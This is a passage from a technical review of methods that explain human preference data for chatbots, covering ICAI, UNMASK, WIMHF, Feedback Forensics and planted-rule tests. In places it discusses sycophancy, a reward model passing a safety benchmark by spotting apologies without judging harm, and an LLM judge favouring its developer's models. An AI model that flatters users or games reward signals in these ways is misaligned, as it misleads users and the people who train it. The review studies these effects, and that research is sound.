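| agrees with user even if factually incorrect | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Length is the strongest trait in MultiPref and PRISM and a close second to formatting on Arena. Politeness helps in MultiPref and PRISM but makes almost no difference on Arena.

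Flattery looks negligible partly because strength is κ multiplied by relevance, which is low for rare traits. In MultiPref, one response compliments the user more than the other in 14% of pairs, and it wins about 73% of those. On Arena, one response agrees more with a user who is wrong in only 5% of pairs, and it wins about 64% of those, whereas in MultiPref such responses usually lose. A table sorted by strength would put all of these effects near the bottom, even though they matter to a developer worried about sycophancy. The toolkit also reports κ and relevance separately, and these are more useful than strength for rare traits.

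All five sets of MultiPref labels favour the same traits, but to different degrees. The strength of verbosity is 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may follow simpler rules. Another possibility is that the experts weighed things the 40 traits don't cover, such as correctness that only an expert could judge.

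The judge measures some traits much better than others. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing the judge's decisions. Where both the judge and the human labels marked a trait as relevant, the judge's choice of response matched the labels 95% of the time for verbosity, 84% for confidence and 64% for factual correctness. The two researchers barely agreed beyond chance on whether confidence was relevant to a pair (kappa 0.10). In a comparison of models, replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge moved one model's score for confident statements from −0.12 to 0.44, while its score for verbosity stayed at −0.85. The length results are therefore much more reliable than those for confidence. Agreement with a user who is wrong is probably even harder to judge, since the judge has to detect the user's error.

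The same measure can compare two models if the label is the model's identity instead of an annotator's choice. In April 2025, Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Arena later published the experimental version's responses, and the researchers had the public version answer the same prompts.

The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, meaning the judge found it the more verbose of the two in at least 97% of pairs. It scored 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. Arena's voters also rewarded length and formatting in the 2024 data, so one would expect both traits in a model tuned to win votes there. Enthusiasm fits less well, with a strength of only 0.03 in that data. The comparison shows how much two models with nearly the same name can differ in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure,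 although it can't show how Meta trained either version.

A fixed list of traits makes results comparable but can be incomplete. When the researchers ran ICAI and VibeCheck on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, ICAI found "level of detail" and VibeCheck found completeness and technical complexity, none of which was among the 40 traits on the list.

### Reasons supplied after the fact

A language model told which response won can almost always give a reason, such as thoroughness if the longer response won or concision if the shorter one did. The first step of ICAI encourages this kind of explanation, and one large study relies on it throughout.

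Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 18,319 single-turn English Arena pairs, excluding ties. For each pair, they told GPT-4o which response the user preferred and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons, which produced 4,469 different phrases. GPT-4o then merged similar phrases in batches until 230 categories remained, and the researchers kept the 21 that occurred in at least 1% of pairs. The most common were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Most pairs have two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

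The paper concludes that these 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in people's preferences. But this figure measures how often GPT-4o's explanations fall into the categories, not how many choices the categories predict. The list includes both thoroughness and conciseness, so it can explain a win by either the longer or the shorter response. Swapping the labels and asking GPT-4o again would be one way to test its explanations. If it explained the false choices just as readily, its explanations would be weak evidence of why people made the real ones.

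Vodrahalli and colleagues tested GPT-4o's reasons on fifty online raters, who saw pairs from the dataset and ticked the reasons they thought applied. They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8%. But the survey told them which response "most people" preferred, so they too were explaining a known result. The alternatives were also often easy to dismiss. For a question about what cars and computers have in common, one option was "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". The survey shows that GPT-4o's reasons are plausible and specific to the conversation, but not that those reasons influenced the original choice.

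Some of the categories do capture real differences between responses. The researchers used DPO to train two small models on the pairs in each category. Training on the "concise" pairs made responses about 60% shorter. According to an LLM judge, training on the "clarity" pairs didn't significantly improve one model's clarity and made the other's slightly worse. Clarity was the most common reason GPT-4o gave, and this result fits the suspicion that it often gave that reason when it found nothing more specific. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers used the same training settings for every category and some traits may be harder to teach this way.

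### How far voting helps

ICAI's fourth step guards against invented reasons. The judge votes without seeing the labels, so a principle has to predict choices in pairs other than the one it came from. "Select the response that mentions drainage" may explain one choice perfectly, but it will apply to almost no other pair, so the filter will remove it. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random selection of principles, agreement fell in all four settings they tried, in one case from 66% to 41%. In the MultiPref comparison, only three of 400 candidates passed the filter for the expert labels and five for the non-expert labels. Most of those that passed favoured more detail.

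Three kinds of bad explanation can still get through. The first is a principle that succeeds by luck. Suppose 400 useless principles are each tested on 65 pairs. Each should match about half the labels, but the luckiest would probably match around 68%. With 1,000 pairs, the luckiest would match about 55%. Either one would fall back to about 50% on a fresh set of pairs. This is why the bias study's second round of votes, on 13,000 pairs, is better evidence than testing constitutions on the 12 or 30 pairs they came from.

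Other principles are so vague that the judge applies its own preferences instead. A judge asked to select the clearer response may select the one it considers better overall. GPT-4o agreed with 73% of AlpacaEval's labels without being given any principle, so a vague principle could score well without explaining the labels. A principle like "Provides a numbered list format" is safer because it leaves less room for interpretation.

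Other principles predict choices only because they accompany the real reason, as lists accompanied length in the example of 400 pairs. Voting on more pairs doesn't separate them from the real reason. Findeis and colleagues accept that their method can't show which principles the annotators used, but they argue that a harmful principle that fits the labels is still a concern, because a reward model could learn it from the same data. They also warn against treating a clean constitution as proof of clean data, since voting can only test reasons that the first model proposed.

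### Proposing patterns without the labels

Another way to keep a model from inventing reasons to fit the labels is to hide the labels from it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows a language model unlabelled examples and asks for recurring surface patterns. The model must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for more than five list items. A second model checks that the code matches its description. No LLM judge is used after that, so the results don't depend on how a judge interprets a word like "confident".

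The program runs each pattern on the data and tests whether it is associated with a label. It corrects for the number of tests, then repeats the successful tests on a separate part of the data. It measures association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If a label is 50% likely without the pattern, an odds ratio of 2 means the label is 67% likely with the pattern.

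Ravuru and Srivastava built this for text classifiers, but they also applied it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. The results differed sharply between its six subsets:

- In Safety, the strongest patterns were refusal phrases. For apologetic refusals the odds ratio was 161, and every example with the pattern had the same label.
- In Ties, which was designed to be neutral, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0.
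- In Focus, length and formatting were associated with the rejected response, and nine of the top ten patterns had nothing to do with particular words.
- In Precise_IF, which tests whether a response follows exact instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

The Safety result may not be a flaw, because a safety benchmark should favour refusals of harmful requests, and refusals often contain an apology. But a reward model could do well on such examples by detecting the apology, without assessing whether the request was harmful. The same shortcut would fail on Arena, where Movva and colleagues found that refusals usually lose. The Ties result is weaker but more surprising, because length has no obvious relevance there.

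The empty result for Precise_IF could mean that the subset has no surface patterns to exploit, or that it has some that the code could not express. The second is plausible because if some prompts ask for bullet points and others forbid them, a preference about bullet points would cancel out, as refusals can. Code of this kind also can't recognise tone or meaning, so UNMASK can find length and stock apologies but would miss most flattery and overconfidence.

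The researchers ran only these first stages on RewardBench 2, without checking whether any reward model uses the patterns. Their work on classifiers shows that a model may not use a pattern even when it strongly predicts the label in the training data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of one label tenfold. The researchers trained two models on the data, then edited the pattern out of test sentences and found that neither model relied on it.

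## Finding features with a sparse autoencoder and testing them by regression

ICAI and UNMASK can only test patterns that a language model has already proposed. Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (short for *What's In My Human Feedback?*), instead starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that finds the ways in which paired responses tend to differ. A language model then names these differences, and a regression tests which of them predict the label. The method doesn't use the labels until the regression, so they can't influence how the language model names the differences. The researchers released the method in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

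### Turning two responses into 32 features

WIMHF subtracts response B's embedding from response A's, and the SAE reconstructs the resulting 1,536 numbers from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. In a batch of 100 pairs, the program keeps the 400 strongest feature values across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. A pair whose responses differ in many ways can therefore have more than four active features, and a pair of near-duplicates can have fewer.

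Feature values can be positive or negative. If a feature represents jokes, a positive value means that response A jokes more, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that the feature doesn't separate them. Standard SAEs don't allow negative values, and Movva and colleagues found that these SAEs learned the same concept twice, once for each response. Training also measures how well the first eight features reconstruct the difference by themselves, which pushes those eight towards broad differences and leaves finer ones to the other 24.

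Thirty-two features is very few for an SAE. SAEs used to interpret the inside of a language model have tens of thousands. The researchers tried up to 128 and found that the extra features didn't improve the prediction of labels and were more often redundant or hard to name. But on Community Alignment, 72 of the 128 features were distinct and had reliable names, compared with 24 at the default setting, so the default list of differences is incomplete.

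Even without labels, the features show what a dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's features mostly concern whether and how a response engages with the topic, such as whether it gives any information about abortion or mentions being an AI. Community Alignment's features mostly concern content, such as luxury, sustainability or community ties. This is probably because PRISM's responses come from many models, while Community Alignment's come from one.

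### Naming the features

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads the prompts and responses from five pairs in which the feature's value is in the top 5%. It then writes a phrase that is true of response A but not of response B, which is why many names are negative, such as "doesn't discuss food or cooking". It makes five attempts per feature, each from a different sample of pairs.

GPT-5 mini then checks every name on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active, judging whether one response fits the name better or neither does. The fidelity of a name is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The program keeps the name with the highest fidelity, but drops the feature if that correlation is not significant after correcting for the number of features. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features remained, depending on the dataset.

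This test removes names that are plainly wrong but keeps some that fit only loosely. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the judge has only three possible answers, while the feature's value varies by degree.

Movva and colleagues also tried splitting up the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler, standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, but it did much worse. On average, only 4.9 of 32 components received a name that passed, compared with 19.6 of the SAE's features. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, found almost the same gap in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They applied the same SAE design to 27,734 pairs from Community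 Alignment, Arena and PRISM, and could name 18 of 32 features with the SAE and 4 with PCA.

It is less clear how stable the features are. Movva and colleagues reran WIMHF on HH-RLHF, once with a different embedding model and once with a different random seed, and matched each feature to the most similar one in the new run. Most of the matches they print are close. For instance, "Asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" matches "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". But every feature has a most similar one in the new run, even if the two are not much alike, and Movva and colleagues don't report how many of the matches were good.

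### From a feature to a win-rate difference

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x)

Here z is the feature's value, x is the number of words in response A minus the number in response B, and α is a constant. The program rescales z and x so that one unit is one standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in z adds β to the log-odds of A winning, which multiplies the odds by exp(β). The paper mistakenly describes β as multiplying the log-odds. On Community Alignment, the feature for writing prose instead of a list has an average β of −0.37. Since exp(−0.37) is about 0.69, one standard deviation more of this feature lowers an even chance of winning to 41%.

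WIMHF also reports a win-rate difference, which is easier to interpret. The program discards pairs in which the feature is inactive and replaces z with D, which is 1 if response A has the feature and 0 if response B has it. After refitting the regression, it averages the change in predicted probability over the remaining pairs:

win-rate difference = average of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)]

The win-rate difference compares how often a response wins when it has the feature with how often it wins when its opponent has it. Because the order of the responses is random, the two probabilities lie about equally far from 50%, so a difference of −31 points means that a refusal wins about 35% of the time and its opponent 65%. The difference is easy to misread as the effect of adding the feature to a response, which would wrongly suggest that a refusal wins 19% of the time instead of 50%.

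The win-rate difference is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1, the same quantity as κ in Feedback Forensics except that WIMHF holds length fixed. Multiplying it by the share of pairs in which the feature is active gives a rough equivalent of "strength" in Feedback Forensics. On Arena, the product is 0.19 × 0.45 ≈ 0.09 for Markdown formatting and −0.31 × 0.16 ≈ −0.05 for refusals. Formatting accounts for more of the overall difference between preferred and rejected responses, even though refusals have a larger effect where they occur.

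### How well the features predict the labels

Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the features together predict labels. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen pair in which A won higher than a randomly chosen pair in which B won. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. For comparison, they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and fit a simple regression on the full difference between the embeddings.

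| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding difference | SAE features | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

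The paper's headline figure of 67% is the average of the five percentages in the last column. Using the average AUCs instead gives 0.172/0.266, or 65%. This difference matters much less than the range of the five percentages, from 30% to 93%. On HH-RLHF, WIMHF's features miss most of what a reward model can learn from the data. About half of the reward model's gain is already absent from the embedding difference, so a better SAE could recover only part of what the features miss.

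The SAE features' high share on Arena is relative to a weak benchmark, because the reward model does worse there than on any other dataset. A stronger reward model might predict more of the votes, which would lower the share. Using a larger model may not be enough, since a reward model with 8 billion parameters did no better on Community Alignment than the smaller one.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. WIMHF never used these explanations, so an LLM judge compared 5,000 of them with the features active in the same pair as a test. The explanation matched at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, one annotator chose a bicycle route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the strongest feature in that pair was the use of a list.

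The match rate is weaker evidence than it seems because the judge was told to ignore direction. If a feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator liked the discussion of AI, that counted as a match. Active features also describe how the responses differ, so they would match more often than inactive ones even if annotators only mentioned whatever stood out. The result shows that the features capture differences people notice, but not that the regression identifies their preferences correctly.

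Finally, three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 of the most predictive features from five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But the raters judged only whether each phrase was clear and worth exploring, not whether it described its feature accurately.

Some of the names are incomplete. In PRISM, a feature named "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" has a win-rate difference of +5 points, while another named "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" has −8. The two names mean nearly the same thing, so both leave out whatever makes one feature liked and the other disliked. Movva and colleagues recommend treating names as a starting point and reading pairs across a range of feature values.

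### The comparison with ICAI

Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, also ran the only direct comparison between it and ICAI. They used the ICAI team's code and settings but took ten principles per dataset instead of the default five. The datasets were Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, Reddit and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of responses to mostly harmful requests. They then entered each method's ten features into a regression that also controlled for length.

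Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of ICAI's. When both methods' features went into the same regression, 34 of WIMHF's and 21 of ICAI's were significant. ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of WIMHF's features.

The test favours WIMHF in at least two ways. First, WIMHF picks its top ten features by the size of their regression coefficients with length held fixed, which is close to the test's own criterion. ICAI ranks principles by right votes minus wrong votes, so a principle that mostly rewards length can rank highly and then lose its significance once the regression includes length. Second, WIMHF's feature values come from the SAE, while ICAI's come from a judge that reads the principle. A WIMHF feature can therefore predict well even if its description is imprecise,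 so the test evaluates the SAE's values more than the descriptions a person would read.

None of ICAI's ten Arena principles covered Markdown formatting or the preference for unsafe responses, and ICAI missed the dislike of sustainability on Community Alignment. ICAI can find formatting on Arena, however, since the 400 candidate principles in Findeis and colleagues' bias study included one about numbered lists that applied to 46% of Arena pairs. ICAI's short list of ten tends to consist of general principles, such as addressing a request "with creativity and clarity". Some features from each method remained significant in the joint regression, so a team with the budget could reasonably run both.

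### What annotators rewarded

The table shows some of the features related to refusals, confidence and style. The last column, calculated from the win-rate difference, shows roughly how often a response with the feature beats one without it at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate difference | Share of pairs | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% | 35% |
| Arena | cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% | 40% |
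| Arena | headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% | 60% |
| HH-RLHF | uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 | 23% | 43% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% | 46% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% | 43% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% | 54% |
| Community Alignment | optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% | 56% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% | 33% |

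The strongest preference on Arena is against refusals. In the pairs with the largest SAE values, voters almost always rejected a correct refusal of a toxic request in favour of a response that complied. Voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual content (−14 points), and this didn't change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. The researchers used the SAE's values to find the pairs responsible, flipped those labels, and measured the effect on a reward model.

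The name "refuses user's request" is too narrow. The feature is active in 16% of Arena pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so in almost half of the active pairs the feature must be responding to something milder, perhaps a partial answer or a warning. The 31 points are an average over both the explicit refusals and the milder cases.

Confidence has no consistent effect across datasets. PRISM participants rated definitive opinions lower, but they rated refusals to give any opinion lower still, and responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering did 10 points worse. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with controversial topics in a balanced way. Reddit users liked definitive answers, but they often ask for practical advice, and a definitive answer to a practical question is different from a definitive opinion on abortion.

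The feature that crowdworkers disfavored in HH-RLHF combines uncertainty with evasion, so it doesn't show that they punished honest uncertainty. When the researchers changed the embedding model, the matching feature was about deflecting a question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". Crowdworkers may have been objecting to early chatbots' frequent failure to understand simple requests. Whatever the crowdworkers had in mind, the researchers worry that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

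Because each dataset has its own SAE, features with similar names are not strictly comparable. To compare datasets, the researchers picked 12 general descriptions and had GPT-5 mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences in Reddit and Arena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was preferred in Arena, but in PRISM it had the most negative effect of the 12 descriptions.

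Responses that took a critical stance, emphasising harms and negative consequences, were more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely on Community Alignment. The paper calls this feature "anti-sycophantic", but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a response can agree with a user by dwelling on the harms of something the user already dislikes. This result and the 12-point advantage for optimistic responses both suggest that Community Alignment's annotators preferred a positive tone.

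The 34-point loss for sustainability seems to come from the model raising the topic where nobody had asked about it. The model had instructions to express diverse values. The loss could be misread as hostility to environmentalism, but 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got a response recommending rented or second-hand clothes. In another, a user asked how to build a website and was told to consider its environmental impact first.

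Other features in the dataset support this explanation. Responses that gave practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critiques gained 36 points, and those with cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lost 25. Annotators apparently wanted an answer to their question. "Mentions sustainability when it is irrelevant" would be a better description, but WIMHF's features come from the responses alone, and relevance depends on the prompt. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

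The same features can also describe other labels for the same pairs, because the SAE never sees the labels. Wedgwood and colleagues used them to compare people with three LLM judges. For fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing, the win-rate difference was about six points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1 as the judge than with people. Claude was also the only judge that tended to reject responses stating a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI. GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's own models 12 points more often than people did. Part of this gap probably reflects differences in how GPT-5.1 and people judge refusals rather than favouritism, because the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not.

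The Reddit results are more directly relevant to length. On questions about academic life, Reddit users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer longer, more formal ones. But GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs, compared with 70% for people in the main dataset. That is far below chance, and reversed labels would produce the same figure if GPT-5.1 actually agreed with Reddit users 70% of the time. This possibility should be ruled out before anyone relies on the result.

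### Disagreement over lists and paragraphs

An average coefficient can hide disagreement between annotators. Community Alignment records who labelled each pair, so Movva and colleagues could let the coefficient vary by annotator. They assumed that the annotators' coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means that annotators disagree about the feature.

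Annotators disagreed most about writing in prose instead of a list. This is also the least popular feature in the dataset, with a win-rate difference of −48 points, so prose beats a list only about 26% of the time. With β at −0.37 and τ at 0.42, an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. No other feature has a τ above 0.22. The preference also varied with age, education and gender.

The same calculation for sustainability, with β at −0.28 and τ at 0.22, implies that about one annotator in ten favoured responses that emphasised it. This preference varied with country and political views, so irrelevance probably doesn't fully explain the low average.

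The researchers then tested whether knowing an annotator's taste in formatting improves predictions. They used up to 16 of a person's conversations to adjust the weight on prose, kept the other weights fixed, and predicted the person's remaining choices. AUC rose by up to 1.1%, a small gain given how divisive the feature is. They adjusted only formatting because it carries little risk, whereas adapting political content to each user could create echo chambers.

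People also differ in their preferences about length. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked in written feedback for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

### What WIMHF leaves out

WIMHF doesn't measure the preference for length itself, because the regression controls for word count. Movva and colleagues say that features resembling length emerge as preferences without this control, but they don't report those results.

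The length control is also imperfect. It assumes that every additional word changes the log-odds by the same amount, and features that are mostly about length can still have large effects. In the Tulu 3 data, a "short, minimal response" appears in 42% of pairs and has a win-rate difference of −34 points, even though preferred and rejected responses have nearly the same average length. This is possibly because a very short response often fails to answer, while extra words make little difference once the answer is adequate, a pattern that a linear control would miss.

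Leaving out the prompt hurts prediction more on some datasets than on others. Adding information about how the prompt and response interact raised the embeddings' average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, but raised it from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF. Wedgwood and colleagues also trained a neural network on the prompt and response embeddings to predict the choices of LLM judges. Features from this network reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the SAE on response differences. But they could name at most 6 of the network's 32 features, compared with 18 of the SAE's. The network added both the prompt and non-linear effects, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

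The SAE's features are likely to miss rare behaviours. Four of the 32 features are active in a typical pair, so the average feature is active in one pair in eight. An SAE is trained to reconstruct embeddings, and a feature for something that seldom occurs or barely changes the embedding does little to improve the reconstruction. A rare topic can still get a feature if it is distinctive. For example, a PRISM feature about Israel and Palestine is active in 2% of pairs.

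None of the named features for the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied describes complimenting the user or agreeing with a user who is wrong, apparently because flattery is not distinctive enough to appear as a feature. The closest are features for encouragement on Reddit and for affirmation on HH-RLHF. Feedback Forensics found a difference in agreement with a mistaken user in only 5% of Arena pairs, so the lack of a flattery feature in WIMHF is not evidence that annotators are indifferent to flattery.

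WIMHF excludes questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. It therefore can't show how often people chose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, which is an important test of overconfidence.

The researchers acknowledge that all the effects are correlations. Each regression tests one feature and controls only for length, so the estimated effect can include the effects of other features that tend to occur with it. For example, refusals on Arena probably contain fewer headings and lists than full answers, so some of their 31-point disadvantage may be due to formatting. A regression with all the features would reduce this problem but not remove it.

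Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the difficulty with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and comes first alphabetically. People immediately see which of these could be a reason, but nothing in a standard preference model favours one over the other. To address this, they have a language model list reasons for choosing each option, without telling it what anyone chose. They then condense the reasons into a few dimensions.

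Restricting a preference model to these dimensions improved predictions of people's choices between films and in moral dilemmas. The researchers didn't run that test on chatbot responses, where 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with roughly 14–17% for films, wines and moral dilemmas. Most differences between chatbot responses are apparently not ones that a language model would give as reasons for choosing a response. An SAE can find some of these differences, but people still have to judge which could plausibly have influenced an annotator.

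## Testing the descriptions against known rules and different judges

Nobody knows the real reasons behind the votes on Arena or PRISM, so it is hard to check a description of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by labeling all the data according to a rule they chose, then checking whether a description method finds that rule. Findeis and colleagues tested ICAI this way. In ICAI, a language model proposes principles, a judge uses them to vote, and the best few form a constitution.

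### Planted rules

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write three datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. In the neutral dataset, the rules are to prefer cats to dogs, one T-shirt colour to another, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the second, the rules are to prefer true, helpful and polite answers, which the judge also prefers. The third reverses every label in the second. Later, the researchers also reversed the labels of AlpacaEval. The table shows how many labels the judge recovered, averaged over six runs.

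| Dataset | With a constitution | Without one | With randomly chosen principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rules | 87% | 38% | 52% |
| Rules the judge shares | 92% | 100% | 69% |
| The same rules, reversed | 84% | 0% | 31% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66% | 27% | 41% |

On the neutral dataset, a reader could have worked out the rules from the best constitution. Its principles included choosing a response that "features a cat instead of a dog", and they mentioned lemon ice cream and the colour blue. The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but this is probably a slip, because the best constitution recovered 29 of the 30 labels and could have recovered only about 20 with the colour backwards. The worst constitution recovered 73% and was harder to decode, with principles such as "select the response that suggests a tangy treat for refreshment".

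A constitution for the reversed dataset included a principle favoring "incorrect details about the US capital". The planted rule was to prefer false answers in general, but all ten pairs for that rule used a question about the capital of the United States. The labels fit the narrow and general principles equally well, so no method could have chosen between them from this data.

These tests were easy because the judge tried to recover the same labels that had produced the constitution, and the researchers did not plant a second feature, such as length, that correlated with a rule. Even so, three principles weren't enough to recover three rules reliably. On the neutral dataset, constitutions with one principle recovered 52% of the labels, those with three recovered 75%, and those with five recovered 87%. The extra principles probably helped because several often covered the same rule, as in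 the best constitution, which had two principles about blue.

### Flipped labels

The AlpacaEval experiment is more realistic because real responses differ in many ways at once. Its ordinary labels are a poor test of the constitution because GPT-4o, the judge, already shares most of the annotators' preferences. When the labels are reversed, a judge that ignores the constitution recovers only 27% of them, so any improvement has to come from the constitution.

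GPT-4o recovered 66% of the reversed labels on 65 pairs that the method hadn't seen. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for finding principles and another 324 for testing them, it recovered 61% with a constitution and 34% without one, so the principles did contain information about the labels.

But that information may be little more than "choose the worse response". Inverting GPT-4o's own choices recovers 72% of the reversed labels, which is better than the constitutions did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles contrary to the model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which picks the worse response even where no principle applies. The best constitution for the reversed labels included a principle for selecting responses with "incorrect or nonsensical logic", but also one for selecting a response that "lists key takeaways clearly and concisely", which is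 not a fault. The judge could have done well even if that second principle were wrong.

Some judges also gained little from the constitutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered 39% of the reversed labels with the constitutions GPT-4o had produced and 36% without them. Claude 3 Opus improved more, from 24% to 59% with the single best constitution. GPT-4o reached 70% with the same one.

The last column of the table gives the results without ICAI's testing and filtering steps. On both reversed datasets, recovery was below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the votes to sort them, the proposals evidently do not point in a consistent direction, perhaps partly because half of them come from the prompt that asks only for bad traits.

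Recovery on reversed AlpacaEval labels also rose to 70% when the researchers kept duplicate principles, and to 72% when the model saw five pairs at a time before proposing principles. Repeating a principle may make the judge follow it when it otherwise would not. Inverting the judge also achieves 72%, so these gains may come from a stronger opposite persona rather than a more accurate description.

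### Fitting the labels without finding the rule

Tests with planted rules have also shown that a model can predict labels accurately without recovering the rule behind them. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) tests a model that infers logical rules from examples with 12 true-or-false features. The rules range from a single feature to four alternatives with three conditions each. The model found a rule logically equivalent to the planted one in 99.5% of the simplest cases but only 24% of the most complex ones, while its label predictions stayed between 85% and 100% correct.

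This model doesn't work with ordinary text, but preferences can have the same structure. For example, an annotator might prefer lists for instructions and prose for condolences. If most prompts asked for instructions, "Select the response with a list" would predict most of that annotator's choices despite being the wrong rule.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recover a written criterion from labeled examples. One model follows a prompt to label texts, for example by whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the texts and labels and writes a prompt that could have produced those labels. The researchers then apply both prompts to new texts and measure how closely the labels match. They compare labels because prompts that sound alike can produce different ones.

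They tested 1,270 criteria with 14 models of up to 73 billion parameters. To estimate how much recovery the test allowed, they used 40 simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Recovery reached this ceiling for 321 criteria, was still rising with model capability for 884, and levelled off below the ceiling for the other 65. Those 65 often depended on identity or membership of a social group, such as a comedian's voice or a community's in-jokes. Giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 still fell short on all of them.

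The labels were for single texts rather than pairs, so these numbers don't measure what share of preferences a description method would miss. They do suggest that more preference data won't always produce a better description. People agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the criteria that the models did poorly on, so annotators could share a taste that a language model can't put into words.

The test can also succeed when the first model applied the wrong rule. Spangher and colleagues point out that a rule like "longer than the median" carries over to new texts very well. If the first model had been asked to find surprising jokes but had labelled the long ones, the second model could still recover the length rule.

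### Discoverer, annotator and executor

When a constitution recovers 65% of the labels, some of the credit may belong to the judge that applied it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried to separate the two. Findeis is one of the authors. They divide the work into three roles:

- The discoverer reads labelled pairs and proposes principles.
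- The annotator applies each principle to each pair, and votes for one response or answers that the principle doesn't apply.
- The executor turns the constitution into a single label for each pair.

In ICAI the executor is an LLM judge, which may ignore the annotator's votes, and nobody can see how it weighs the principles. Clifford and colleagues compared it with executors whose rules are explicit. Majority vote counts the votes equally. Priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training pairs. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to the votes, and LightGBM, a standard program, sums the outputs of many small trees.

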